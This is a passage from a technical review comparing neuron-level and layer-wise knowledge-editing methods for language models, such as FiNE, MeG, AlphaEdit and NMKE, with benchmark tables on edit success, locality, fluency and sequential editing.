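AlphaEdit does little better than MEMIT on other-relation locality in Qwen3, and worse in GPT-J (48.1% against 53.2%). This isn't surprising, because AlphaEdit protects the keys of other facts but can't protect a key that those facts share with the edited one. The comparison is also a little unfair to AlphaEdit, because it tests single edits, while AlphaEdit is mainly meant to keep a model stable over long sequences of edits.

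Yang and colleagues also adapted FiNE to make models refuse harmful requests. On a benchmark of adversarial prompts, this raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's share of safe responses from 11% to 99%.

They also tested whether the contribution score finds neurons specific to one word, using models that describe images. For each thing in an image, such as a horse or a statue, they took the neuron with the highest score for that word. On a scale from 0 to 1, these neurons averaged 0.63 for their own word and 0.04 for other things in the same image. So the top neurons for different words are mostly different, and none of them seems to respond to everything in the image. The test is partly circular, though, because they chose each neuron for its high score on the same word they then tested it on.

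### Adding a neuron instead of changing old ones

FiNE changes neurons that the model already uses for other purposes. Other methods leave those neurons unchanged and add new ones. T-Patcher, an earlier method, attaches extra neurons to the last FFN, but the number of neurons grows with the number of edits. MeG, from *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (Wan, Lao and colleagues, 2025), adds only one neuron and changes its weights for every question.

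To prepare MeG for a set of edits, they do the following:

1. Add one neuron to an FFN and, for each fact separately, train only that neuron until the model gives the new answer. Save the resulting weights with the question.
2. Train a text encoder to give different wordings of a question similar representations.
3. Train a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images from text, to generate the neuron's weights from the encoded question.
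4. Train a small "familiarity" network to assign each edited question an arbitrary label from 0 to 9.

The labels in step 4 are arbitrary, but training on them makes the network's predictions confident for questions it has memorised and their close paraphrases, and uncertain for others. For each new question, MeG measures the entropy of the network's output. If the entropy is high, the question is probably unrelated to any edit, so MeG sets the extra neuron's weights to zero and the neuron has no effect. Otherwise, the diffusion model generates weights for the neuron, and the language model uses it to answer.

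The neuron goes into layer 9 of GPT-J or layer 14 of Llama 3. Wan and colleagues chose these layers without tracing, by trying edits throughout each model and seeing where the edits succeeded.

They tested MeG with 10,000 edits, a scale FiNE isn't specifically designed for. The table shows results for freely generated answers. "Locality" here is the share of unrelated questions whose answers stay the same, whether or not they were right.

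| Model and dataset | Method | Edit success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, zsRE | MEMIT | 88.1 | 62.5 | 20.3 |
| | PMET | 74.5 | 55.0 | 16.3 |
| | MeG | 99.1 | 61.7 | 84.0 |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | MEMIT | 95.6 | 54.6 | 26.2 |
| | PMET | 96.7 | 66.8 | 23.5 |
| | MeG | 99.0 | 61.0 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3, zsRE | MEMIT | 75.7 | 50.9 | 10.5 |
| | PMET | 65.4 | 54.6 | 20.7 |
| | MeG | 98.9 | 61.3 | 85.0 |
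| Llama 3, CounterFact | MEMIT | 86.5 | 39.3 | 9.6 |
| | PMET | 89.3 | 54.3 | 14.2 |
| | MeG | 98.5 | 46.1 | 61.0 |

MeG is far ahead on locality, but on CounterFact it generalises less well than PMET in both models. Much of the locality comes from the familiarity network. When Wan and colleagues removed it after 10,000 zsRE edits to Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, locality fell from 91.1% to 48.9%. MEMIT scored only 7.1% on the same model, so the single neuron does less damage than MEMIT's rewritten matrices even when it is always on. Removing the network also raised generalisation from 59.7% to 64.3%, apparently because the network had been rejecting some genuine paraphrases.

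The diffusion model mainly improves generalisation. Replacing it with a plain feed-forward generator cut training time by 90% and kept edit success and locality high on Llama 3, but generalisation after 10,000 edits dropped from 61.3% to 45.5%. Generating the weights takes about 0.03 seconds per question on Phi-2, or 6% of the total response time.

MeG is closer to an external memory than to a FiNE edit. It stores the new facts in the diffusion model, and without that model the language model goes back to its old answers. A FiNE edit is part of the language model's own weights and needs no other software. But two FiNE edits may have to change the same neuron, whereas MeG gives each question its own weights.

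The published results don't show whether MeG or FiNE has better locality. Wan and colleagues didn't compare the two, and they tested MeG on zsRE and CounterFact, whose usual locality questions are about other subjects. FiNE's locality results are almost entirely about other relations of the same subject. Those questions could be harder for MeG, because a network that has memorised a question about Jean Smart's occupation may also classify "Where was Jean Smart born?" as familiar. MEGA's scope detector appeared to make this kind of mistake with Prince's mother and sibling.

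## Where the gain in locality comes from, and what it costs

FiNE changes different weights from ROME, and fewer of them. Pan and colleagues credit precise localisation for the better locality, but an edit to any twenty neurons might leave most other facts unchanged simply because it is small. One of their ablations distinguishes between these explanations by applying the same editing procedure to the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

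### Random neurons keep most of the locality

The results are for single edits from KnowEdit's counterfactual set. "Other objects" is again the forgetfulness test.

| Model | Neurons | Edit success | Aliases | Other-relation locality | Other objects | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Selected | 99.8 | 90.6 | 84.2 | 54.2 | 545.7 |
| | Random | 85.6 | 60.8 | 85.0 | 63.8 | 589.1 |
| LLaMA 2 | Selected | 99.9 | 89.8 | 92.6 | 65.0 | 547.6 |
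| | Random | 98.9 | 73.9 | 89.4 | 72.8 | 560.6 |
| LLaMA 3 | Selected | 100.0 | 89.6 | 90.5 | 63.0 | 567.1 |
| | Random | 100.0 | 79.0 | 84.1 | 54.7 | 556.9 |

On LLaMA 2, FiNE preserves 89.4% of the answers about the subject's other relations when it edits random neurons, while ROME preserves 49.1%. FiNE's lead over ROME is therefore 40.3 points without localisation, compared with 43.5 points when it edits selected neurons. Random selection lowers the score on aliases much more, from 89.8% to 73.9%, which is about the same as ROME's 72.2%. The score for reasoning with the new fact also drops to ROME's level, from 41.5% to 34.6%.

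On GPT-J, random neurons seem to have slightly better locality (85.0%) than selected ones, but their edit success is only 85.6%, and a failed edit may leave other answers alone because it changed little. If the failed edits preserved every other answer, the successful ones would average about 82% locality, a little below the score for selected neurons. This estimate is rough because edit success probably gives partial credit for answers of several tokens. The loss on aliases is also the largest of the three models, at 30 points.

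Localisation helps locality most clearly on LLaMA 3. Every edit to random neurons succeeds there, so failed edits can't distort the comparison, and choosing neurons by localisation still adds 6.4 points of locality on other relations and 8.3 on other objects. But editing random neurons already achieves 42 of the 49 points that FiNE gains over ROME.

Even random neurons can produce a new fact. Wan and colleagues found that adding a single neuron was enough for the vast majority of text edits, including long passages. They point out that the neuron has two weight vectors with thousands of entries, and that it doesn't have to store the whole fact from scratch. FiNE leaves its neurons' input patterns unchanged, so it can't change when they fire, but it can adjust about twenty output vectors.

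The small size of FiNE's edits seems to explain much of their locality. Localisation mainly helps an edit carry over to other names for the subject.

### The layer matters as well as the size

Editing random neurons still differs from ROME in the location of the edits as well as their size. Random neurons can lie in many layers, while ROME edits layer 5 of the LLaMA models. Pan and colleagues also restricted FiNE to one layer at a time, picking the highest-scoring neurons within it.

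| Layer | LLaMA 2: success | Aliases | Other-relation locality | LLaMA 3: success | Aliases | Other-relation locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.0 | 73.7 | 80.2 | 85.0 | 52.1 | 86.2 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 80.3 | 85.7 | 84.8 | 54.4 | 90.1 |
| 15 | 100.0 | 86.9 | 90.7 | 97.6 | 76.8 | 90.8 |
| 20 | 100.0 | 87.3 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 81.0 | 94.7 |
| 25 | 100.0 | 85.8 | 95.4 | 96.3 | 83.2 | 92.4 |
| Any | 99.9 | 89.8 | 92.6 | 100.0 | 89.6 | 90.5 |

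When FiNE and ROME change the same matrix in layer 5 of LLaMA 2, FiNE preserves 80.2% of the other-relation answers, 31 points more than ROME, so most of its lead doesn't depend on using higher layers. Moving FiNE's edits to layer 25 adds another 15 points. The KL term in FiNE's objective explains little of the lead, because removing it lowers other-relation locality only from 92.6% to 92.3%. The two methods still differ in other ways. For example, only ROME averages over random prefixes.

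The results in low layers also show the limits of the contribution score. Editing the top-scoring neurons in layer 5 of LLaMA 2 works no better on aliases than editing random neurons did in the previous experiment (73.7% against 73.9%). In layer 5 of LLaMA 3, it works far worse (52.1% against 79.0%). Direct contributions to the output may be a poor guide to neurons that act mostly through later layers, but confining the whole edit to one layer could also weaken it.

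Some single layers beat the unrestricted method on locality, but none matches it on aliases. Pan and colleagues recommend choosing the layers by score unless there is prior evidence for a particular one. They found a similar trade-off when they increased the number of neurons per token from 1 to 20: portability generally improved and locality slightly declined.

Removing localisation from ROME lowered its edit success by only two to three points across the three models and raised its other-relation locality by 12 to 14 points, but lowered its fluency by 57 to 85 points. Pan and colleagues see the small fall in success as evidence that causal tracing isn't essential, which agrees with what Hase and colleagues found.

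### The cost in fluency

FiNE does not edit the last three layers, a restriction Pan and colleagues call layer freezing. The next table shows the results when FiNE can choose neurons in those layers too.

| Model | Unedited fluency | FiNE | Without freezing | Locality with freezing | Locality without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 612.3 | 545.7 | 451.3 | 84.2 | 78.4 |
| LLaMA 2 | 583.3 | 547.6 | 407.9 | 92.6 | 75.5 |
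| LLaMA 3 | 607.1 | 567.1 | 411.3 | 90.5 | 78.8 |

On LLaMA 2, the unfrozen version writes more repetitively than the same model after ordinary fine-tuning, which scores 500.9. Its other-relation locality also falls by 17 points although the edit is no larger, which shows that a small edit can still do harm. Few layers come after these neurons to moderate their output, so a changed neuron probably promotes the new answer almost directly whenever it fires.

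The penalty on repeating the new answer matters more without freezing. Removing it then lowers LLaMA 2's fluency from 407.9 to 351.2, compared with a drop from 547.6 to 531.7 with freezing.

Freezing doesn't prevent all of the loss in fluency. FiNE's fluency on LLaMA 2 is 36 points below the unedited model's (41 by the paper's main table, which gives 542.3 for the same setting), while ROME's is only 6 points below. FiNE loses 67 points on GPT-J and 40 on LLaMA 3. Editing random neurons instead gives more fluent text on GPT-J and LLaMA 2, which suggests that part of the loss comes from changing neurons chosen because they promote particular words. But random neurons give less fluent text on LLaMA 3, and failed edits may again inflate their score on GPT-J.

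FiNE is sometimes more fluent than layer-wise methods. On the one-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.2, it scores 561.3 for fluency, compared with 522.9 for ROME and 473.8 for MEMIT. Pan and colleagues say that FiNE sacrifices some fluency without compromising the model's language capabilities. The claim about capabilities needs more evidence, because their only general measure of the edited model's language is a count of repeated word sequences, which can't detect errors in grammar, reasoning or code.

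### Other subjects with the same answer

*ALOE* (2026), a paper on another editing method, divides editing into deciding what to add to the hidden states (the "write" problem) and deciding which hidden states should receive it (the "address" problem). If the address is too narrow, the edit misses rewordings, and if it is too broad, the edit changes unrelated answers. FiNE chooses neurons because they promote the old answer, and its address is the set of prompts that activate them.

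In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, the edit changes Pam Hupp's citizenship from the United States to the Navajo Nation. In GPT-J, the three highest-scoring neurons promote words such as "USA", "United" and "Government". These neurons presumably also help the model answer questions about other Americans, so editing them to promote "Navajo Nation" would have much of the same effect on those answers. ROME is less exposed to this problem because its key represents the subject.

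KnowEdit hardly tests for the danger to other subjects. CounterFact would test for it directly, because its locality prompts are about other subjects with the same original answer. FiNE appears to have no published CounterFact result, so this danger is inferred from how the method works rather than measured.

The closest evidence in KnowEdit comes from the forgetfulness test, where the edited neurons probably fire too. FiNE gets its lowest locality scores on this test, although the layer-wise methods mostly do worse.

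Averages over other relations could hide a similar problem. *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025) introduces a benchmark, FINE-KED, that divides such questions into three levels by how closely their relation resembles the edited one. The easy level includes a person's children and awards, the middle level includes places of birth and death, and the hard level includes a country's capital and head of state. For FiNE, similarity between the answers may matter just as much. An edit to someone's birthplace changes neurons that promote place names, so it might be more likely to change the model's answer about where that person died than its answer about their children.

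### Protecting facts with the same relation

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Editing Memories Through Few Targeted Neurons*, give direct evidence that facts share neurons. They adapted causal tracing to single neurons, adding noise to the whole prompt, and applied it to 1,000 facts that GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium can recall. About 1% of the neurons made a large contribution, and these "targeted neurons" overlapped heavily between facts with the same relation. On average, a relation's most common targeted neuron was among those found for 99.4% of its facts in GPT-2 small and 94.8% in GPT-2 medium. Similar relations, such as "created by" and "developed by", also shared neurons.

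Their method, TNF-DA, fine-tunes only the targeted neurons and adds training data to protect the facts that share them. The extra prompts combine the edited relation with randomly chosen subjects. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{gen} + \alpha\, D_{KL}\big(P_\theta[\,\cdot \mid p^r]\,\big\|\,P_{\theta_0}[\,\cdot \mid p^r]\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{gen}$ rewards the new answer, $p^r$ is one of the extra prompts, and $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are the original and edited weights. To change Pam Hupp's citizenship, the method would also train on prompts about the citizenship of other people and penalise any change in the model's predictions. It doesn't matter whether the model knew their citizenship, since the aim is only to keep its answers as they were.

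Zhou and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 XL with 2,000 CounterFact edits, using only facts that the model already got right. "Locality" here means other-subject locality.

| Method | Edit success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| TNF-DA | 98.5 | 87.2 | 79.4 |
| Random neurons | 94.5 | 66.0 | 32.1 |
| Targeted neurons, extra data chosen at random | 98.5 | 88.6 | 56.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.8 | 70.0 | 30.7 |
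| ROME | 99.6 | 95.1 | 80.5 |
| MEMIT | 90.2 | 76.4 | 96.0 |

Choosing extra prompts with the same relation raises locality by more than 22 points over choosing them at random. In a separate experiment, editing the right neurons without extra data to preserve other answers gave a locality of only 42.1%, meaning that the answers for most other subjects changed.

Random neurons do very badly here, with locality barely above that of ordinary fine-tuning. This doesn't necessarily contradict Pan and colleagues' ablation, because TNF-DA tests other subjects instead of other relations and changes both the input patterns and the output vectors of its neurons. It also edits 1% of GPT-2 XL's neurons, about 3,000, which isn't a small edit by FiNE's standards. Zhou and colleagues found that training converges more slowly with random neurons, so the edit may also need larger changes to reach the new answer.

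The result makes it harder to assume that FiNE has good locality on other subjects, although it may do less damage because it changes far fewer neurons. FiNE's objective could include the same protective prompts, but optimisation would take longer. Even with them, FiNE might not be better than a layer-wise edit, because TNF-DA still has slightly lower locality than ROME and generalises less well.

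### Routes that a narrow edit misses

An edit can also fail because the model has another route to the old answer. In *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such routes in three models that process both images and text. They asked about each fact in three ways: in text alone, with an image and a question that doesn't name the subject, and with an image and a question that does. For each version, they ranked neurons by essentially the same contribution score that FiNE uses.

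In InstructBLIP, the top 50 neurons for text-only questions had an overlap of only 0.018 with those for questions about an unnamed subject in an image, and the overlap for the top 1,000 was only 0.022. Naming the subject in the image question made little difference, since the neurons for the two kinds of image question had an overlap of about 0.93. An edit made with an image could therefore miss most of the neurons that contribute directly to the answer to a text-only question.

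FiNE was one of their baselines. The table gives the percentage of exact matches when the models generate their answers freely.

| Model | FiNE: image and text | FiNE: text only | DECODE: image and text | DECODE: text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 86.5 | 68.3 | 91.7 | 96.3 |
| LLaVA | 97.0 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 94.5 |
| Qwen-VL | 92.3 | 79.8 | 97.6 | 92.7 |

DECODE, their own method, edits the two sets of neurons one after the other, training one set with image questions and the other with text questions. It removes most of FiNE's weakness on text, but in LLaVA it succeeds less often than FiNE on image questions.

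The edits show much less separation between the two routes than the low overlap suggests. In LLaVA, the overlap is also very low, yet 92.7% of FiNE's edits carry over to text. InstructBLIP answers 86.7% of the text questions correctly after DECODE edits only the image neurons. An edit to one set of top-ranked neurons can affect the other route even when the two sets barely overlap, perhaps because the lower-ranked neurons overlap or because the edited neurons are active on both routes. Low overlap is therefore a reason to suspect that some edits will fail, but it can't be used to estimate how many.

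When Fu and colleagues edited the text and image neurons together as one larger set, success and generalisation improved over editing only the neurons for the combined input, but locality declined. FiNE's locality scores in these experiments were only 18% to 49%. These scores don't contradict the 84% to 93% on KnowEdit, because they come from a different benchmark and measure how similar freely generated answers are before and after the edit. But they show that FiNE's good locality doesn't extend to every model and test.

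FiNE is also likely to struggle with multi-hop questions, since its score is likely to miss query neurons. *ACE* reports that methods that edit only value neurons soon reach a limit on these questions, and that editing more layers doesn't help and can do harm. Larger edits have this kind of problem too. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) argues that even ROME and MEMIT leave the old fact stored and suppress its retrieval by redirecting attention.

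### Success under realistic scoring

The usual scoring can hide failures of this sort. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a more realistic test based on ordinary question answering. The usual scoring gives the model only the question, supplies each correct answer token before asking for the next, cuts the output to the length of the correct answer, and gives partial credit for matching tokens. In the realistic test, the question comes with context, such as an instruction, the model generates until it stops naturally, and another language model judges the whole answer.

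They also built a benchmark, QAEdit, from 19,249 questions in existing question-answering datasets, and edited each model only on the questions it had answered wrong. These are the edit success rates for single edits to Llama 3, using a slightly corrected version of ROME.

| Benchmark | ROME: usual | ROME: realistic | MEMIT: usual | MEMIT: realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 99.6 | 82.0 | 98.2 | 80.3 |
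| CounterFact | 99.9 | 87.7 | 99.8 | 88.2 |
| QAEdit | 98.7 | 69.1 | 96.7 | 64.9 |

The drop on zsRE and CounterFact shows that the new questions aren't the main cause. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the overestimate to teacher forcing and to cutting the output at the right length. Suppose a model gets each token of a five-token answer right 95% of the time when all the earlier tokens are correct. It would score 95% under teacher forcing but produce the whole answer by itself only about 77% of the time ($0.95^5$). Cutting the output makes "Los Angeles Los Angeles Los Angeles" look like a perfect answer.

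Some methods' scores drop much more than others'. GRACE, which stores edits outside the model's weights, falls from 99.9% to 1.8% on QAEdit with Llama 3, mainly because the edited model gives the right answer and then generates errors after it. A near-perfect score under the usual procedure is therefore a poor predictor of how a method will do under the realistic one.

Yang and colleagues didn't test FiNE, but Pan and colleagues used the same toolkit, EasyEdit, and probably teacher forcing as well. FiNE's edit success of almost 100% should therefore be lower in practice, but nobody has published by how much. Cutting off the output may favour FiNE, since its text is more repetitive than ROME's. Teacher forcing can also raise locality scores, because it replaces an edited model's wrong token with the reference token before the model predicts the next one. This affects every method in the comparison,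 so FiNE may still lead on other relations even if the absolute scores are too high.

### What comes before the question

Even a sentence placed before the prompt can bring back the old fact. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, built the CHED benchmark by putting such sentences before CounterFact prompts. They used Wikidata to find words connected to the subject, the old object or the new object, and had a language model write a sentence using each one. For an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, one sentence is about FIBA, the international basketball federation.

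An edit counts as successful only if the model mentions the new object within 50 tokens and doesn't mention the old one. The scores are for Llama 3 after 1,000 edits. CoRE is Park and colleagues' own method.

| Preceding sentence | MEMIT | PMET | CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9 | 79.1 | 92.4 |
| Names the old object | 46.4 | 36.0 | 55.4 |
| Contains a word linked to the old object | 72.7 | 57.6 | 83.1 |
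| Contains a word linked to the new object | 88.0 | 76.3 | 93.2 |
| Names the new object | 93.6 | 85.2 | 95.1 |

The fall in the second row is partly due to the strict criterion. A model that has just read about basketball may mention it again even while correctly saying that Jordan plays soccer. The third row is more convincing because the sentence needn't name the old object, and MEMIT still loses 18 points and PMET 21. In another test with a shorter output, Park and colleagues put the same kind of sentence in the user's message, and MEMIT's success fell from 86.5% to 73.9%. An edited chatbot might go back to the old fact because of an innocent remark by the user.

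CoRE adapts MEMIT to reduce this effect. It optimises the new value with preceding texts made from the subject and both objects, and penalises differences between the hidden states these texts produce. Success improves most after distracting sentences, while locality for other subjects is about the same as MEMIT's (34.8% against 34.7%).

CHED hasn't been used to test FiNE either, and the result is hard to predict. FiNE fits each edit to one plain prompt, without the random prefixes that ROME and MEMIT use, which should make it more sensitive to context. Zhou and colleagues found that adding such prefixes when fine-tuning their targeted neurons raised generalisation from 88.9% to 95.8% and locality from 27.0% to 42.1%. But a sentence about basketball might also activate the neurons that FiNE has changed, which would strengthen the push towards "soccer" along with the distraction. Whether this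 would offset the distraction depends on how much of the old answer reaches the output through attention and unedited neurons.

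## Many edits in a row: neuron masks and sparse features

Most of the results so far come from single edits or from one large batch. A deployed model needs corrections as its errors turn up, so each edit starts from the weights the previous edit produced. Researchers call this sequential or lifelong editing. Methods that edit one fact almost perfectly can ruin a model within a hundred such edits.

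### Why errors accumulate

The toy layer from the account of ROME shows the problem on a small scale. The first edit made the key for the Olympic Games, $(1,1)$, return $(3,1)$. Suppose the next edit concerns a subject whose key is $(2,-1)$. The original matrix returned $(2,-1)$ for this key, and the new fact needs $(2,1)$. But the first edit has already moved the output to $(1.2,\,-1)$, so the second edit has to repair that shift as well as store the new fact. ROME's formula gives

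$$\begin{pmatrix}1.4&1.6\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.4\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.6&1.2\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The second fact is now exact, but the output for the Olympic Games has moved from $(3,1)$ to $(2.8,\,0.5)$. The total squared error on the two old keys has risen from 3.2 to 4.88. A matrix fitted to both new facts at once would have hit both targets, but with an error of 5.78 on the old keys. Batching therefore keeps new facts from disturbing each other, but it doesn't necessarily protect the old ones.

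ROME's matrix $C$ doesn't prevent this, because it summarises keys from Wikipedia text and contains no special entry for a fact edited yesterday. After $T$ edits, the output for any other key $k$ has moved by

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Lambda_t\,(C^{-1}k_t)^T k$$

The total grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$ if the terms point in unrelated directions, because they partly cancel, and in proportion to $T$ if they share a direction.

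Editing several layers creates a further problem, because a change in layer 4 alters the stream that layers 5 to 8 read, and therefore their keys. Layer 8 may still hold an earlier fact under its old key, but the model no longer produces exactly that key. The estimate of $C$, made before the first edit, also becomes less accurate.

### How soon editing methods collapse

In one batch of 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J, PMET had an edit success of 96.9%. In *Edit Less, Achieve More*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied PMET one edit at a time to the instruction-tuned Llama 3 (8B), and its success on zsRE was 39% after 10 edits and 2% after 100.

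The two results differ in the model used as well as the order of editing. Accumulated errors can hardly explain PMET's score of 39% after only ten edits, when MEMIT scored 98% and ROME 96%. Liu and colleagues used EasyEdit with its standard settings, so the low score could be due to the tokenizer fault in EasyEdit's version of PMET or to unsuitable settings.

ROME and MEMIT are better evidence of collapse, because they began well and fell to 10% and 6% after 100 edits. The number of edits before collapse varies. On GPT-2 XL, MEMIT still had 81% success after 100 edits and fell to 5% by 500. In *MicroEdit*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested MEMIT on the base version of Llama 3 and got 76% after 100 edits and 0% after 1,000.

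Pan and colleagues tested FiNE on GPT-J with 100 to 800 facts edited at once. ROME already performed poorly at 100, and all its scores approached zero as the number rose. FiNE still worked, though less well than with single edits. It came close to MEMIT on aliases, logical consequences, reasoning and the forgetfulness test, but Pan and colleagues don't claim the same for edit success or other-relation locality. They suggest that changing only a few neurons reduces interference between facts.

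This experiment tests how many facts FiNE can change together. It gives little evidence about a long sequence of edits, which could repeatedly change the same neurons. FiNE chooses neurons that promote the old answer, so editing the citizenship of two people from Indian to something else would probably change some of the same output vectors. The changes add up, so a shared neuron would promote both new answers whenever it is active.

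### AlphaEdit: writing where the old keys aren't

AlphaEdit, the MEMIT variant that appeared in earlier comparisons, tries to prevent the damage by restricting the direction of each update. It multiplies the update $\Delta$ by a projection matrix $P$, chosen so that $PK_0 = 0$, where the columns of $K_0$ are the keys to preserve. The edited matrix then gives the same outputs for these keys as before:

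$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 + \Delta PK_0 = WK_0$$

This holds for any $\Delta$, so the method can fit the new fact as closely as it likes within the remaining directions.

The two old keys in the toy layer already use both of its dimensions, so the projection allows no edit. If we add a third neuron that neither key uses, the old keys become $(2,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and the projection allows changes only to the third neuron's output vector. If the new key is $(1,1,1)$ and its output has to change by $(2,0)$, we can add $(2,0)$ to that vector without changing the old outputs. But if the new key is $(1,1,\,0.1)$, the vector has to change by $(20,0)$. Any later key that uses the third neuron with an activation of 1 would then have its output changed by $(20,0)$, ten times the intended amount.

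In a real layer, the old keys have some component in almost every direction. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as free if the keys have very little component in it, so the protection is only approximate. It also depends on keys collected from the original model. Liu and colleagues suspect that a fixed projection fails over long sequences of edits because the model's activations drift away from those keys.

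### NMKE: a mask on AlphaEdit's update

Liu and colleagues kept AlphaEdit's procedure and added a mask that decides which neurons each update may change. Their method, NMKE (Neuron-Specific Masked Knowledge Editing), works in layers 4 to 8 of Llama 3 as follows:

1. Score each neuron by how much it raises the log-probability of the answer, as Yu and Ananiadou did, but with the neuron's output amplified by a factor $\lambda$. This gives a score $I_{j,i}$ for prompt $j$ and neuron $i$.
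2. Rank the neurons in two ways. A "knowledge-general" neuron has a positive score on many prompts, so its rank depends on the number of positive scores. A "knowledge-specific" neuron has a high score on at least one prompt, so its rank depends on its maximum.
3. Decide what share of each ranking to keep from the entropy of the scores. If many neurons have similar scores, the entropy is high and the mask admits more of them.
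4. Compute AlphaEdit's update and apply it only to neurons that passed either test.

The share in step 3 is $\rho = aH + b$, where $H$ is the entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. In practice, the share varies only from 30% to 40% for general neurons and from 20% to 30% for specific ones.

The paper's equation 3, which defines the score in step 1, wrongly equates the gain in log-probability with a difference between softmax values, which are plain probabilities. If a neuron raises an answer's probability from 1% to 2%, the log-probability rises by 0.69, but a rise from 50% to 51% adds only 0.02, even though the plain probability rises by 0.01 both times. The mistake is probably only in the notation, since Liu and colleagues also tested the two scores as separate variants. After 1,000 edits, the variants were within two percentage points of each other on every measure,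 and the log version matched the main results.

The main experiments make one edit at a time, which raises a doubt about step 2. If an edit uses only one prompt, the count of positive scores can only be zero or one, so it can't identify neurons that respond consistently. Identifying them requires several prompts per edit, such as different wordings of the fact.

The mask is also not very sparse. It includes between 6,072 and 7,320 neurons in each layer, or 42% to 51% of Llama 3's 14,336. Over five layers, that is roughly 125 to 150 million weights, compared with fewer than 100,000 for a FiNE edit to GPT-J or LLaMA 2. Although NMKE chooses neurons individually, its edits are much closer in size to MEMIT's than to FiNE's.

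### What happens when general neurons are switched off

The distinction between general and specific neurons comes from an experiment on LLaMA 2. Liu and colleagues scored neurons on biology and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, then switched off the highest-scoring ones. The unaltered model answered 37.5% of the college biology questions correctly. Switching off the top 10 neurons that were active across all the tasks lowered this to 4.2%, and switching off the top 50 lowered it to 0.7%. Switching off 10 or 50 neurons specific to the biology task lowered it by only 2.0 and 6.3 points, respectively.

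The drop in accuracy probably isn't a loss of knowledge. The model scored far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options because it produced brackets, stop words or corrupted symbols instead of answers, so the test doesn't measure what it still knew about biology. The ten neurons may be necessary for producing any text at all. On high-school chemistry, switching off ten task neurons lowered accuracy from 36.9% to 22.7%, about the level of guessing, so such neurons aren't always as dispensable as the biology result suggests.

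NMKE edits general neurons, even though Liu and colleagues showed that switching them off does a lot of damage. An edit changes a neuron's output vector only slightly, which is very different from removing the neuron. Of the four selection strategies they compared, editing only general neurons best preserved locality and programming ability, although the full mask had higher edit success.

### Two thousand edits and more

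The table gives results on zsRE in per cent, for Llama 3 with one edit at a time.

| Edits | AlphaEdit: success | Generalisation | Locality | NMKE: success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 98 | 97 | 93 | 90 | 95 |
| 100 | 99 | 95 | 86 | 95 | 95 | 86 |
| 500 | 96 | 87 | 71 | 96 | 87 | 82 |
| 1,000 | 93 | 84 | 58 | 95 | 85 | 77 |
| 2,000 | 32 | 28 | 6 | 94 | 85 | 71 |
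| 5,000 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 86 | 74 | 59 |

AlphaEdit is better for short sequences of edits. NMKE has lower success after 10 edits, as one would expect, since it removes part of an update that AlphaEdit had fitted to the new fact. As edits accumulate, NMKE becomes the better method, on locality well before it does on success.

On CounterFact, NMKE again remains effective over more edits than AlphaEdit, with 98% success after 2,000 edits compared with 22%. But its locality at that point is only 38%, and before AlphaEdit collapses, NMKE generalises less well than AlphaEdit (65% compared with 76% after 1,000 edits).

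The large gap also seems to depend on the model, since AlphaEdit collapsed on Llama 3 but not on GPT-2 XL or Qwen2.5 (7B) at the same number of edits. After 2,000 zsRE edits to GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit had 89% success and 62% locality, close to NMKE's 90% and 65%. On Qwen2.5 (7B), its success was 92%, compared with 96% for NMKE.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the edited Llama 3 could still do other tasks. After 3,000 zsRE edits with AlphaEdit, it scored 26% on MMLU, about the level of guessing, and zero on school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval). After the same number of edits with NMKE, it scored 59%, 64% and 26% on these tests, respectively. By 5,000 edits, NMKE's mathematics score had fallen to 40%, so its errors also accumulate, but much more slowly.

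### Does the choice of neurons matter?

NMKE changes the original weights less than AlphaEdit does. After 2,000 edits, the average cosine similarity between the original and edited weights in layer 8 was 0.89 with NMKE and 0.64 with AlphaEdit. This smaller change could explain much of why NMKE performs better after many edits, regardless of which neurons its mask selects.

One ablation splits the mask into neurons that pass both tests and neurons that pass only one. These are the scores in per cent after 1,000 edits.

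| Neurons edited | Success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that pass both tests | 72 | 60 | 84 |
| Only those that pass one test | 82 | 70 | 82 |
| All selected neurons | 95 | 85 | 77 |

Either part alone gives weaker edits but better locality than both together. This is consistent with the amount of change being decisive, though the neurons' roles could also have an effect.

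A second ablation replaces the mask with a soft version that scales each neuron's update by its score instead of removing some updates entirely. It did about as well as NMKE on success after 1,000 edits, but had ten points less locality. By the count labelled 2,000, its success had dropped to 72% and its locality to 19%. Leaving many neurons completely unchanged therefore seems to help. (The label may be wrong, since NMKE's scores there, and AlphaEdit's in a neighbouring table, are identical to those for 1,500 edits in the main results.)

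None of the ablations includes the obvious control, a random mask of the same size. This control matters here because FiNE kept most of its locality with randomly chosen neurons.

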